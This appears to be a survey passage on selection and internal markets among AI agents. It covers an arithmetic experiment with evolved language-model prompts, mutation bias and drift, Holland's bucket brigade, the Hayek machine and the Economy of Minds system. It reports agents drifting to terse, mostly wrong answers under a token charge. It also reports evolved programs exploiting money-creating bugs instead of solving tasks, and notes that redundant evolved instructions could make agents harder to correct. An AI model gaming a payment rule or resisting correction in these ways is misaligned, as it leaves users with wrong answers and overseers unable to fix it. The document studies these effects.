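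In the two market conditions, each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer and let them write as much as they liked. The other had no fines but charged one unit per token. To replace a bankrupt agent, the program chose a parent at random from the five most profitable survivors. The language model then rewrote the parent's prompt "with variation", and the new agent started with 1,000 units.

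Under these rules, an agent breaks even at 80% accuracy in the first market and at 100 tokens per answer in the second. The initial agents were right 37% of the time and wrote about 310 tokens per answer. On average they lost a little over 200 units a round in either market. At that rate, an agent goes bankrupt in its fifth round.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
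|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| No selection | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Agents in each market came to do more of what that market paid for. By the last round, every run with fines had accuracy and token use at least as high as every run with a token charge. When the experiment stopped, the average agent in the token market used 160 tokens and was losing 60 units a round, so there was still pressure to write less.

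Accuracy fell in the token market because this model gets more sums right when it writes out the steps. Across all 1,751 agents, average accuracy and average token use correlated at 0.82. The correlation was still 0.78 without selection, so it came from the language model, not the market. This correlation is close to the covariance of 0.8 in the worked example, but it is between measured behaviours, and Pilgrim and colleagues did not estimate how much of it is inherited.

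The prompts show how the behaviour changed. Late prompts in the market with fines included "Double-check your calculations" and "you think out loud", while those in the token market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

No agent could have planned this. Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote their prompts had access to the payment rule, and the agents got no feedback, had no memory of earlier rounds and could not communicate with each other. Some rewrites happened to make agents terse, and those agents kept their money long enough to become parents.

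Accuracy fell in the token market because the market penalised the long answers that accuracy depended on. The payment rule also left accuracy out, so it could be called badly chosen, like the exploited scores in evolutionary search. But that omission would not have lowered accuracy if accuracy had been independent of length.

The study shows that a correlated response can happen in language-model agents, but it provides little evidence of how common it is. Pilgrim and colleagues used one model and one kind of task, arithmetic, which they chose because they already knew that accuracy and length go together. They also adjusted the mutation prompt, the population size and the number of rounds in a pilot. The two markets differ in both the fine and the token charge, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of either. Many real markets price both traits, but none in the study did. Customers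 who check answers would presumably abandon an agent that is right 10% of the time, so the result applies best to work that customers cannot or do not check.

### Rewriting without selection

The third condition had no payments or bankruptcies. In each round, the program removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen survivors. Prompts still varied and children still inherited from parents, but no prompt had an advantage. Any consistent trend would therefore have to come from the mutation operator, the language model that rewrote the prompts.

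Accuracy rose from 38% to 67% anyway. The rise was not statistically significant after correction for the study's 12 tests (*p* = 0.117), but ten runs can easily miss a real effect of this kind. Pilgrim and colleagues say they cannot rule out some mutation bias, since accuracy and token use both changed as they would if answers became more elaborate. A model asked to vary an instruction may tend to add advice to be careful and show the work.

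Without the neutral runs as a control, selection would have appeared to explain the whole rise from 37% to 94% in the market with fines. The neutral runs rose about half as much. Mutation probably contributed less than half of the market's rise, though, because the market replaced only 0.74 agents a round, compared with two in the neutral runs, and its prompts were rewritten fewer times. Final accuracy was significantly higher in the market than in the neutral runs, but token use was not, so the experiment does not show that rewarding accuracy makes agents write more.

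The token market's result looks stronger against the control. The market replaced 1.99 agents a round, almost exactly the neutral rate, so its final accuracy of 10% is better compared with the control's 67% than with the initial 37%. If rewriting does raise accuracy, selection had to offset that increase as well.

Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, studied language-model mutation without selection. They ran chains in which a model mutated a small program 300 times in a row, and they accepted every valid result. The programs controlled an agent on a grid, with instructions such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn left". The researchers counted the distinct programs in each chain and the distinct "skeletons", which keep a program's structure but ignore details such as whether it turns left or right.

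A conventional operator that replaced random parts of the program produced about 143 skeletons per chain, compared with about 10 for the typical language-model chain. In 87% of the 150 chains, more than 93% of mutations returned to a structure that had already appeared, and some chains ended up alternating between two programs.

The wording of the request had a large and unpredictable effect. Asking for "exploratory modifications" produced an average of 140 skeletons, about as many as the conventional operator. Asking for "a small mutation" produced 1.7, even though 300 small changes could add up to a large one. In a smaller comparison of seven models, one chain from Claude Sonnet 4 never left its first skeleton, while one from GPT-5 Mini with reasoning visited 225. The ranking of models is tentative because Gurkan and colleagues used a single small programming language and ran only one chain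 for each combination of model and wording in that comparison. The evidence that a language model can be a strongly biased mutation operator is much firmer.

Ordinary text drifts in a similar way. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, passed texts through chains of 50 language-model calls, each of which rephrased the previous text, continued it or took inspiration from it. For each property of the text, such as its length, they fitted a line to predict the final value from the initial one:

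*final = I + s × initial*

If *s* is between −1 and 1, repeating the process brings every text towards the same value, *I*/(1 − *s*), called the attractor. For example, with *I* = 300 characters and *s* = 0.4, the attractor is 500 characters. A text of 1,000 characters would have 700 after one chain, 580 after a second and 532 after a third. Texts approach the attractor faster when *s* is closer to zero.

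Perez and colleagues found that looser instructions produced a stronger pull. The mutation prompt in the arithmetic experiment was very loose because it let the model add or remove sentences and constraints and change the framing. The direction of drift depended on the model. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral made them longer. The arithmetic market could therefore start from a different bias if another model rewrote the prompts.

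Earlier work on selection among language-model agents lacked a neutral control. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), 12 agents played a game in which the recipient of a gift gets twice what the donor gives up. After each of ten generations, the richer half survived, and new agents wrote their strategies after reading those of the survivors. Populations using Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative, and those using GPT-4o became less cooperative. As Pilgrim and colleagues point out, this design cannot rule out bias in how the models write new strategies. Running the same game with randomly chosen survivors would have helped separate that bias from the effect of selection.

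### Losing lineages by chance

In a small population, a prompt can disappear or take over by chance, without being better or worse than the others. Biologists call this drift. Each neutral run of the arithmetic experiment began with 20 founding prompts, and after 25 rounds an average of only 6.7 of them still had descendants. If the process continued long enough, one founder's descendants would take over the whole population, and by symmetry each founder would have a 1 in 20 chance of being that ancestor. Even an excellent new prompt can vanish if the program happens to remove it before copying it.

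Selection speeds up the loss of founding lineages. The market with fines ended with an average of 5.1 founding lineages and the token market with 1.3. In eight of the ten token runs, every surviving agent descended from one founder. Descendants inherit everything in the founder's prompt that later rewrites don't remove. If the winning prompt was terse and happened to be rude, rudeness could spread with terseness even if the language model had no general tendency to combine them. Repeating the experiment helps distinguish a chance association, which should differ between runs, from a tendency of the model, which should recur.

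Shared ancestry reduces the evidence each run provides. Twenty agents that inherited similar prompts are not 20 independent observations, so Pilgrim and colleagues based their significance tests on ten averages per condition, one for each run. A designer who evolves a single population and finds that all the survivors are honest, or all deceptive, may be seeing a trait they inherited from one lucky ancestor.

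Keeping a population varied can slow its improvement. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) tested remedies for early convergence in evolved prompts, such as choosing parents at random, bringing in new candidates and "fitness sharing", which lowers the score of candidates that closely resemble others. With fitness sharing, the prompts improved slowly on the task.

### Robustness to mutation

When mutations are frequent, selection can favour the ability to keep working after a mutation, even if no score measures it. Wilke and Adami (2003), in *Evolution of mutational robustness*, explain this with two types of organism. One in ten mutations is harmless to type A, two in ten are harmless to type B, and the rest are fatal. If half of all offspring carry a mutation, 55% of A's offspring and 60% of B's survive, so B grows about 9% faster when both copy themselves at the same speed.

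Now suppose A copies itself 1.5 times as fast as B. Growth depends on copying speed times the share of offspring that survive. If half the offspring are mutated, A scores 1.5 × 0.55 = 0.825 and B scores 0.6, so A grows faster. If all of them are mutated, A scores 0.15 and B scores 0.2. In this example, B grows faster once mutations affect more than about 91% of offspring.

In 2001 Wilke, Adami and others tested the idea in Avida, the software world of self-copying programs. They let 40 strains evolve for 1,000 generations at a low mutation rate and at a high one. The strains that evolved at the low rate tended to copy themselves faster. The researchers then ran contests within the 12 pairs that differed most in speed. The faster strain won every contest at low mutation rates and lost every contest at high ones, even in the two pairs where it copied itself more than ten times as fast as its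 rival.

The researchers called this "survival of the flattest". On a map where height represents fitness, the fast strain sits on a high, narrow peak, so most mutations sharply reduce its offspring's fitness. The slow strain sits on a lower, flatter peak, where mutations do less damage. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* argues that the flattest are still the fittest, because robustness, like copying speed, is part of fitness.

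Digital organisms can become robust to mutations without carrying useless code to absorb them. Wilke and Adami report that organisms became more robust even when their programs had a fixed length, apparently by adding redundancy and giving up highly optimised functions. *Reducing Epistasis and Pleiotropy Can Avoid the Survival of the Flattest Tragedy* found that organisms were also more robust when each gene affected fewer traits and genes interacted less. These organisms could stay on higher fitness peaks at mutation rates that would otherwise have driven them off.

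Evolved prompts may be subject to the same pressure, because the language model rewrites the whole prompt for every new agent. If an agent is terse because of a single phrase, its descendants become wordy as soon as a rewrite drops that phrase. A prompt that repeats the instruction to be terse in several ways is more likely to pass it on, even if its own answers are slightly longer. One fragment from the token market, "no reasoning, no steps shown, no explanation", repeats itself in this way, but Pilgrim and colleagues did not test whether the repetition helped the prompt survive rewriting. If it did, repetition could also make an agent harder to correct, since a person who deleted one bad instruction would leave others with the same effect.

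## Markets inside one system that decide which part acts

In an internal market, the agents are parts of a single system and pay each other, usually for the right to act next, whereas the agents in the arithmetic market sold answers to a customer and never traded with one another. The part that bids the most takes the next step and pays its bid to the part that took the previous one. Designers have used such payments since the 1980s to work out which parts of a system are useful, something a score for the whole system doesn't show.

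### Credit assignment and the bucket brigade

Credit assignment means working out which earlier steps or parts deserve credit for a later reward. It is difficult because many useful steps bring no immediate reward. For example, a chess player who wins on move 40 may have won because of move 12. An evolutionary algorithm that scores whole agents avoids the problem, but it cannot distinguish a useful part from a useless one in the same agent.

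Holland (1985), in *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm*, proposed a solution for classifier systems, which consist of many if-then rules that read messages and post new ones. One rule might post "obstacle ahead" when a sensor reading changes, and another might respond to that message by turning the wheels. If several rules match the current messages, they bid against each other, and only the highest bidders act. Each rule has a strength, *S*, which serves as its wealth, and its bid is

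*b = c × r × S*

Here *r* measures how specific the rule's condition is, and *c* is a small constant such as 1/8. A winning rule loses its bid, which is shared among the rules that posted the messages it responded to. When a reward arrives from outside, all the rules active then share it equally. This scheme is called the bucket brigade, and Holland compared each rule to a middleman who buys from suppliers and sells to consumers.

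Suppose three actors take one step each, with bids of 2, 5 and 8, and the system then receives a reward of 9.

| Actor | Pays | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 5 from the second actor | 3 |
| Second | 5 | 8 from the third actor | 3 |
| Third | 8 | 9 from outside | 1 |

No part of the system acted before the first actor, so the first actor's payment of 2 leaves the market. The first actor makes a profit of 3 even though it acted two steps before the reward, and no part of the system had to record the whole sequence.

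Suppose a rival outbids the second actor by offering 6, but leaves the system in a worse state, for which the next actor pays only 4. The rival loses 2 every time it wins. If it starts with 20 and cannot bid more than it has, it is down to 4 after eight wins, and the second actor's bid of 5 beats it again. An actor can avoid running out of money only if it pays no more, on average, than it earns from the state it produces.

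In Holland's scheme, bids adjust automatically. Suppose a rule bids one-eighth of its strength and receives 9 whenever it acts. At a strength of 40, it bids 5 and ends with 44, so it next bids 5.5 and ends with 47.5. Its strength stops growing at 72, where it pays out the same 9 it receives. As its bid rises, the rule before it earns more and bids more too. Credit therefore moves back about one step with each repetition of the sequence, and Holland estimated that it takes about *n* repetitions to reach a rule that acts *n* steps before the reward. A rule that stays active throughout a long plan, such as "going home", can shorten this. It shares in the final reward and, the next time the rule that started the plan acts, passes some of that reward directly to it.

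Bidding can also help a rough general rule survive. The rule "If the road is clear, drive on" is wrong when the light is red. "If the road is clear and the light is red, stop" is more specific and so tends to bid higher. When this exception wins, the general rule doesn't pay its bid and so avoids a loss. A classifier system can therefore keep a few general rules and add exceptions, instead of learning a separate rule for every case.

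*Hierarchical Credit Allocation in a Classifier System* warned that the bucket brigade might not adequately reinforce long chains of rules. *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) later reported that classifier systems had rarely kept chains of more than a few rules stable.

### The Hayek machine

Baum and Durdanovic blamed the way trade works in classifier systems. Several rules act at once and share the reward, so a rule can profit by being active at the right moment even if its action does harm. Their alternative was a version of the Hayek machine, which Baum introduced in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996). It auctions the entire world to one agent at a time.

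Each agent is a small program, and an auction works as follows:

1. Every agent simulates its actions on the current world and returns a number, in effect its estimate of what the resulting state is worth.
2. It bids that number, or all its wealth if it has less.
3. The highest bidder pays the previous winner and carries out its actions.
4. It collects any reward from the world, and then the winning bid in the next auction.

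An agent with more than ten times the standard starting capital creates a mutated copy of itself and gives the copy that starting capital. In return, the parent receives a tenth of the child's profits plus a small constant. Every agent also pays a tiny tax on each instruction it executes, which favours programs that need little computation. If an agent's wealth falls below its starting capital, the system removes it and returns the rest of its money to its parent, so parents bear the losses of bad children. The researchers wrote the first agent by hand, and it only produces random programs.

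In this design, everything has an owner, trades are voluntary, and trading neither creates nor destroys money. An owner that does not want to sell can outbid everyone at no cost, because it pays itself. If no agent accepts a losing trade, a newcomer cannot profit at the others' expense, so it can make money only by increasing the total reward the system earns from the world. Random programs accept losing trades at first, but those programs go broke. Deliberately breaking these principles made cooperation collapse.

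Baum and Durdanovic tested the machine mainly on Blocks World, a standard planning problem. Their version had four stacks of coloured blocks. The machine had to copy the first stack onto the second, moving one block at a time and using only the other two stacks as workspace, and then declare that it had finished. It received a reward only if the copy was perfect. With three colours, a stack of 200 blocks has about 10⁹⁵ possible arrangements, so memorising solutions is impossible.

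After about a week of training, the Hayek machine's best run solved almost 90% of problems with target stacks 200 blocks high. Hundreds of agents acted in turn on each problem, and the only reward came at the end. Competing methods, including neural networks and genetic programming, solved stacks of at most eight blocks, and the eight-block result came from an easier version in which the program didn't have to detect when it had finished. Both the 200-block and eight-block results depended on a built-in function that counted how many blocks in the copy were already correct. Without that function, the Hayek machine evolved an approximation of it and solved stacks of about 50 blocks. In other runs it evolved the exact function, but this ran so slowly that the machine reached only 20 blocks in a week.

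The auction broke a long problem into stages, although nobody had specified how to divide the work and no agent had a plan for the whole. A few "cleaners" removed blocks from a faulty copy, about a thousand "stackers" each tried a different way of adding correct blocks, and "closers" declared the problem solved. Bids rose with the number of correct blocks, so the stacker that would make the most progress usually won. When a block low in the copy was wrong, the stackers bid little and a cleaner won.

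The machine learned to solve about half of each randomly scrambled Rubik's cube. In one set of runs, it put about ten of the small pieces in place, completing the first layer and two pieces of the next. Progress then stopped because each further step needed a longer sequence of moves that would not disturb the finished part, and random mutation was unlikely to find one.

The machine also solved 15 of the 40 puzzles sold with Rush Hour, a game about freeing a blocked car, though never more than nine in a single run. Genetic programming with the same instructions solved none of the full puzzles. In one solution, the winning bids were 6.7, 7.4, 9.2, 13.7 and 13.9, followed by a reward of 13. The same agent won the last two auctions, so it paid itself the 13.9. It had paid the previous owner 13.7, so it lost about 0.7 on this puzzle, but it was making a profit on others.

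### Bids as estimates of value

Bids that rise as a solution gets closer resemble the estimates used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. Many of its methods estimate a Q-value, the total future reward to expect from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting optimally afterwards:

*Q\*(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q\*(s′, a′)]*

*E* is the average over possible outcomes, *r* is the immediate reward, *s′* is the next state, and *γ* is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. An agent in an internal market also receives *r*, plus the winning bid for *s′*. If the next agents bid their Q-values and payments are discounted, the current agent can pay up to its own Q-value without an expected loss. In the chain with bids of 2, 5 and 8, all three states are worth 9 if the sequence always succeeds and there is no discount, so rivals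 have room to offer more.

Baum reported that prices in the first Hayek machine came to estimate future reward. Bull notes in *On using ZCS in a Simulated Continuous Double-Auction Market* that a 1994 classifier system with discounted payments is very similar to Q-learning, a standard method of learning how much future reward to expect from each action in a given situation. But these observations did not establish that agents competing for their own profit would arrive at the right bids.

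*Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) uses the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Under this rule, it is an equilibrium for each agent to bid what it values a state at. An agent that values a state at 7 does best to bid 7, because with a lower bid it could miss the chance to buy at 6, and with a higher one it could have to pay 8.

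When auctions run in sequence, the Vickrey rule creates money, because the seller receives the highest bid while the buyer pays only the second-highest. A winner can then raise its bid without paying more and inflate the prices of earlier states. Chang and colleagues solved this by giving every agent a clone that performs the same action. The top two bidders then value the state equally, so the winner pays what it bid.

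The winner's profit at time *t* is

*U = r + γ b(t+1) − p(t)*

where *b(t+1)* is the highest bid in the next auction and *p(t)* is the price the winner paid. Chang and colleagues proved that a society of cloned agents has a Nash equilibrium in which each agent bids its optimal Q-value. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own behaviour. The winner in each state is then the agent with the best action, so purely local transactions produce an optimal policy for the whole system. Each agent only has to care about its profit from the current trade.

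The theorem does not guarantee that learning agents will find this equilibrium, because there may be others. Suppose two agents value a state at 1 and 2, and bid 100 and 0. The first wins, pays nothing and gains 1. The second would have to pay 100 to win, so neither has a reason to change its bid, and the worse agent keeps acting. Adding clones makes such outcomes less likely because a clone competes for the same profit.

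Unlike the Hayek machine, this design has a fixed set of agents, which learn their bids through reinforcement learning instead of going bankrupt. In a simple task where the only reward was at the far end of a row of six positions, societies without clones failed to learn the best policy. A version with clones and conserved money learned fastest. In a harder task, agents had to straighten images of handwritten digits for an existing classifier, and each agent could apply only one fixed shift or rotation. The classifier then identified the digits correctly 93.3% of the time on average. In a navigation task, the society also adapted faster than a single network when the rewarded goal changed. Chang and colleagues suspect that local payments let agents change more independently, and they found that fewer of the society's weights changed during the adaptation.

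*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) treats all these designs as "deep markets", in which one good, the whole state, passes from agent to agent. It proposes a "wide market" that divides the state into many goods, so that each agent would buy and value only what it uses, and many agents could act at once. However, finding prices for many goods together can be computationally intractable, and the proposal assumes a procedure for doing it. A forum post, *price recursion is the rational theory of reward*, develops the correspondence with reinforcement learning further. It equates the price at a good's destination with the value of the action that sends it there. The prices still depend on a final consumer's preferences, which must come from outside the market.

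An ordinary neural network can also be written as a deep market in which only the agents that match its layers have wealth. But ordinary training calculates which way to change each parameter, while a market has to try out agents more or less blindly and keep many more of them in memory. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh therefore suggested using language models as the agents. Each would add a step of reasoning to a shared message, and human feedback would supply the final reward.

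### Economy of Minds

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes an internal market of language-model agents. The agents share one model, whose weights stay fixed, and differ in their prompts, bids and wealth. Each agent's prompt has separate instructions for when to wake up and what to do. At each step, the highest bidder among the awake agents acts, pays its bid to the previous actor and keeps any reward.

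Agents in the Hayek machine calculate a new bid for every state, but a bid in Economy of Minds never changes. The system sets it the first time a new agent wakes up:

*new bid = highest competing bid + ε*

In its first auction, a newcomer bids the highest awake competitor's bid plus a small, random, positive increment *ε*, and it keeps that bid in every later auction. If the awake competitors bid 3 and 7 and the increment is 0.2, the newcomer bids 7.2. It is certain to win its first auction, so the system tries out every agent that ever wakes up. Qi and colleagues also tested bids chosen by the language model, one constant bid for everyone, and bids proportional to wealth, but the fixed newcomer bid worked best.

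Agents pay rent at intervals, so an agent that never acts eventually runs out of money. The system removes bankrupt agents and creates new ones, either by making small variations to the richest agent's prompt or by amending the prompt of a bankrupt or poor agent to correct what went wrong. If an agent goes bankrupt during a training task, the system removes it, restores the survivors to their earlier state and reruns the task, up to a set number of times. The published algorithm does not take a new agent's starting wealth from its parent, so it conserves money less strictly than the Hayek machine did.

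Before testing, Qi and colleagues freeze the population. Bids still determine which agent acts, but there are no payments, rent, births or bankruptcies. Test scores therefore measure the population as training left it.

Bids in the population can approach the right value even though no agent ever changes its own. An agent that bids too little makes a profit, and its descendants enter just above it and take over its work. An agent that bids too much goes broke. Theorem 1 states this for a single type of situation, or context, *x*. Let *V\*(x)* be the highest expected income, including the next agent's payment, that any eligible agent could earn by acting there. Let *β(x)* be the highest bid among the agents that keep winning there and never go bankrupt. Then, with probability one,

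*V\*(x) − ε_max ≤ β(x) ≤ V\*(x)*

where *ε_max* is the largest possible increment. The theorem requires that:

- the context keeps recurring;
- payoffs are bounded, and their distribution does not change over time;
- new agents follow the novice bidding rule;
- whenever the highest solvent bid is more than *ε_max* too low, there is some chance that a nearly optimal agent will enter.

In the proof, the upper limit holds because an agent that bids more than its expected income loses money on average, so it must eventually go bankrupt if it keeps winning. The lower limit holds because, if bids stayed too low, good newcomers would have endless opportunities to enter at a profitable price. Each has a fixed chance of surviving forever, so sooner or later one of them does.

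The second and fourth conditions are demanding. An agent's income depends on the next agent's bid, which shifts as the population evolves, so payoffs are unlikely to keep the same distribution during training. The fourth condition assumes that the language model can write a nearly optimal prompt. Gurkan and colleagues studied mutation chains that often returned to a few program structures, which is a reason to doubt this assumption. A fixed bid must also serve every context in which the agent wakes up. If acting is worth 4 in half of the cases and 10 in the rest, a bid of 6 is profitable on average, but it is too high when acting is worth 4 and too low when it is worth 10.

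### What the language-model market achieved

Qi and colleagues started with "partial" agents, each limited to part of a task. For MATH, a set of competition problems, the agents were planners, executors and verifiers that could write only 64 to 256 tokens at a time. They trained on 100 problems, from easy to hard. With Llama-3.1-8B, the initial population solved 15.9% of test problems. The best trained run solved 57.0%, but the average across runs was 43.9%, lower than the 51.9% solved by a single agent that used the same model and could work on the whole problem.

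| Task | Mean | Best run | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | 43.9% | 57.0% | 51.9% for one unrestricted agent |
| Financial research | 52.5% | 65.0% | 45.0% for one unrestricted agent, 50.0% for debating agents |
| Scientific research | 8.5% | 20.0% | 1.8% mean and 5.0% best for group-evolving agents |
| Cost of moving data between clouds (lower is better) | $673 | $657 | $930 for OpenEvolve, a single evolving coding agent |

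The financial test had only 20 tasks, so each was worth five percentage points. The market's average lead over debating agents, which discuss a problem without trading, was half a task. The scientific test also had 20 tasks, and its mean is taken over stages of training. The data-transfer result is stronger, because the market's average cost over three attempts was 28% below OpenEvolve's, and it used 30 rounds to OpenEvolve's 300.

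In a fifth task, the agents searched for efficient ways to run 24 neural-network calculations on a chip. The score was energy multiplied by delay, so lower was better. The market averaged 39.3 across the calculations, compared with 43.1 for an unrestricted agent with the same model and 80.2 for an existing specialised method.

Qi and colleagues also removed parts of the system on the financial task:

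| Version | Mean | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| No auction | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| No rewriting of rich agents | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| No amendment of failed agents | 26.0% | 40.0% |

Removing the auction lowered the score by an average of 4.5 points, which is less than one test task is worth. Removing either way of creating agents lowered it by at least 19 points. On this evidence, the system gained much more from producing new prompts than from auctioning the right to act, although it also used agents' wealth to help choose whose prompts to rewrite.

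Multiplying the rent by ten, cutting rewards to a fifth or multiplying rewards by four lowered the average score on MATH by only two to five points. The best runs fell further, from 57% to between 44% and 47%. A population that trained on the hardest problems first finished at about 47%, compared with about 57% for one that started with the easiest.

The surviving agents became more careful. In the scientific task, descendants of one executor took part in nine of the eleven successful training episodes. The executor's original prompt had four general instructions. The evolved prompt had eight, including instructions to check that there were enough equations to solve for the unknowns and to substitute the answer back into them. One early success took ten steps, with verifiers repeatedly checking the executor's work. A later one took three steps and involved no verifier, although some difficult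 problems still led to long exchanges. In the data-transfer task, an evaluator that had run resource-intensive tests on useless changes gained instructions to run lighter checks first.

A market that penalises wasted steps could plausibly have produced these changes. But the language model that amended the prompts also had information about past failures, and the neutral runs of the arithmetic experiment suggested that such a model may add advice to be careful even without selection. None of the reported ablations randomly chose which agents to rewrite and remove, so how much the market contributed to this caution is unknown.

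## What goes wrong when an internal market's rules are loose

An internal market works only if agents make money by helping the system and lose money by harming it. The Hayek machine relied on strict rules about ownership and payment to ensure this. When Baum and Durdanovic ran versions that broke some of these rules, the agents found ways to make money without solving the task. Other distortions come from the way a market compares its parts, so they remain even when every payment is accounted for.

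### Shared rewards and free money

Shared rewards in Holland's classifier systems let a rule profit from a harmful action if it is active at the right moment. Suppose two rules split a reward of 12 for completing a job and succeed nine times in ten, so each earns an average of 5.4 per attempt. A third rule then becomes active near the end and interferes, cutting the success rate to six in ten. Each rule now receives 4 per success, or an average of 2.4 per attempt. The system's income has fallen from 10.8 to 7.2 per attempt, but the third rule earns 2.4 instead of nothing, so it profits as long as its bid is lower than that.

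Baum and Durdanovic call this a tragedy of the commons. They see a similar weakness in Avida and other simulated ecologies, which evolve complex behaviour but do not assign credit accurately. In the Hayek machine, one agent at a time owns the whole world, so an agent that damages it bears the loss by selling it for less.

Trading must also neither create nor destroy money. In some runs, new agents arrived with money from outside the system, and more than once a bug in the code created money. Each time, the system immediately learned to exploit the new source, and cooperation on the actual problems disappeared. For example, if every newcomer arrives with 10 units of money that no other agent gave up, an established agent can survive by selling worthless states to newcomers that bid too much.

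The machine of 2000 closed this loophole by making parents pay their children's starting capital, which was zero until some agent first earned a reward and from then on equalled the largest reward earned. Economy of Minds has no such rule. Its resets after a bankruptcy limit the damage, because the survivors lose whatever the bankrupt agent paid them in that attempt. But a newcomer that starts with 10 and overpays by 6 is still solvent after one task, so the seller keeps the money. Qi and colleagues report no ablation that tests whether agents learned to survive on such payments.

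Draining money from the system too fast is also harmful. When Baum and Durdanovic let this happen, the economy collapsed to essentially random agents, presumably because good and bad programs went broke alike and selection could not favor the good ones. In the published pseudocode, the Hayek machine's tax on computation is a millionth of a unit per instruction, so 100,000 instructions cost 0.1, while solving a ten-block problem earned 10.

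A tenfold increase in rent harmed Economy of Minds much less, perhaps because its rent was still small after the increase. The two systems also create new agents differently. A random program is very unlikely to stack blocks correctly, but an agent whose prompt a language model has just written may be useful from the start.

### Owners that cannot refuse to sell

In the Hayek machine, the highest bidder always wins, so an owner that values the world more than anyone else can keep it. Some classifier systems instead draw the winner at random, with each bidder's chance proportional to its bid. When Baum and Durdanovic tried this rule in the Hayek machine, it never solved problems of more than six blocks and made no progress on Rubik's cube. The block runs failed even with the built-in counting function that had helped the standard machine solve most 200-block problems. Because nothing else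 was changed, this is strong evidence that the rule for choosing the winner matters.

If the auction draws its winner at random, with chances proportional to the bids, the best agent wins 80% of auctions when it bids 8 and its only rival bids 2. It then has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of acting at all ten steps of a ten-step task. With a thousand agents making similar bids, the best one would hardly ever act. The draw also weakens ownership, since an owner can bid 8 to keep the world and still lose it to an agent that pays 2.

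A random draw gives low bidders an occasional chance to prove themselves. Economy of Minds gets this benefit without a lottery, because each newcomer bids just enough to win its first auction.

### Useful programs that go bankrupt

Even when nobody can cheat, some useful programs cannot survive in a market. To stay solvent, an agent needs, on average,

*next bid + outside reward ≥ own bid*

If the only reward comes at the end of a chain, bids must not fall along the way, and every agent that makes a profit before the end must be followed by a higher bidder. People who write rules by hand tend to use high bids to give urgent rules priority, which can conflict with this pattern. According to Baum and Durdanovic, Baum and the economists Martin Lettau and Harald Uhlig noticed the conflict independently.

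A rule that stops a car at a red light has to outbid the general rule "drive on". If the general rule bids 3, the stopping rule might bid 6. When the light turns green, the general rule acts next and pays the stopping rule only 3, so the stopping rule loses 3 each time it stops the car. With a fixed bid, it eventually goes bankrupt. If its bid depends on its wealth, as in Holland's scheme, the bid falls towards 3, where it no longer reliably beats the general rule.

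This may limit what a market can learn. The language of classifier systems can express any computation, but it is unclear whether the set of programs that are stable in a market still can.

One remedy is to pay for partial progress. In the example, a reward of 3 for stopping at the light would cover the loss. Baum (1999) reports in *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* that a Hayek machine learned to solve Blocks World problems of any size when it had intermediate rewards and some simple features. But the designer then has to decide what counts as progress, which brings back the danger of a badly chosen score. The later machine avoided this on Blocks World because its agents' bids reflected how close the problem was to a solution, rather than how urgently a rule needed to act.

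Economy of Minds went back to one fixed bid per agent. Suppose an executor that bids 3 and a verifier that bids 5 take turns. In each round, the executor pays the verifier 3 and the verifier pays the executor 5. Until a reward arrives, the executor gains 2 per round and the verifier loses 2. Careful checking can therefore be unprofitable for the agent that does it.

In the scientific task, some later episodes succeeded without a verifier. Qi and colleagues say this is because the executors had learned to check their own work. In one such episode, verifiers were still in the population but decided not to wake up, which supports that explanation. But a market in which checking loses money would also favour verifiers that wake up less often, and no experiment separates the two effects.

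### Rules that profit from good times

A market can also credit a rule for circumstances the rule did not create. Uhlig and Lettau (1999), in *Rules of Thumb versus Dynamic Programming*, call this good state bias. They studied a decision-maker that compares rules by averaging over past experience. Because each rule may apply in only some situations, these averages can favour rules that apply only when times are good.

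Their version of a classifier system gives each rule a strength, as Howitt and Özak, in *Adaptive Consumption Behavior*, explain. After a rule acts, its strength *S* moves part of the way towards

*u + βS′*

where *u* is the immediate benefit, *S′* is the strength of the rule that acts next, and *β* is a discount factor. When several rules apply, the strongest one acts.

Suppose each period is equally likely to bring good or bad times, whatever anyone does. A careful rule applies in both, and yields 10 in good times and 2 in bad times. A careless rule applies only in good times and yields 8. So the careful rule is the better choice in good times and the only choice in bad times. Let *β* be 0.9.

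If the careful rule always acts, it earns 6 on average, and its strength settles around 60, because 6 + 0.9 × 60 = 60. If the system then tries the careless rule in good times, that rule earns 8 and is followed by a rule with a strength of 60, so its strength moves towards 8 + 0.9 × 60 = 62. It then overtakes the careful rule and starts to act whenever times are good.

| | Careful rule's strength | Careless rule's strength | Average benefit per period |
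|---|---|---|---|
| Careful rule always acts | 60 | 62 | 6 |
| Careless rule acts in good times | 47 | 53 | 5 |

Once the careless rule has taken over, the careful rule acts only in bad times, so its record gets worse and the careless rule's lead grows. The mistake is to compare averages from different circumstances. In good times alone, the careful rule would be worth 10 + 0.9 × 60 = 64, more than 62.

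If good times occur 80% of the time, the outcome depends on history. A careful rule that always acts has a strength of 84 and stays just ahead of the careless rule, whose strength is 83.6. But if the careless rule takes over good times first, the strengths settle at 69.2 for the careless rule and 63.2 for the careful one, so the careful rule cannot recover. An earlier paper, *Rule of Thumb and Dynamic Programming* (Lettau and Uhlig, 1995), showed that what a classifier system learns is in general not unique and may differ from the best policy even when the system could have adopted that policy.

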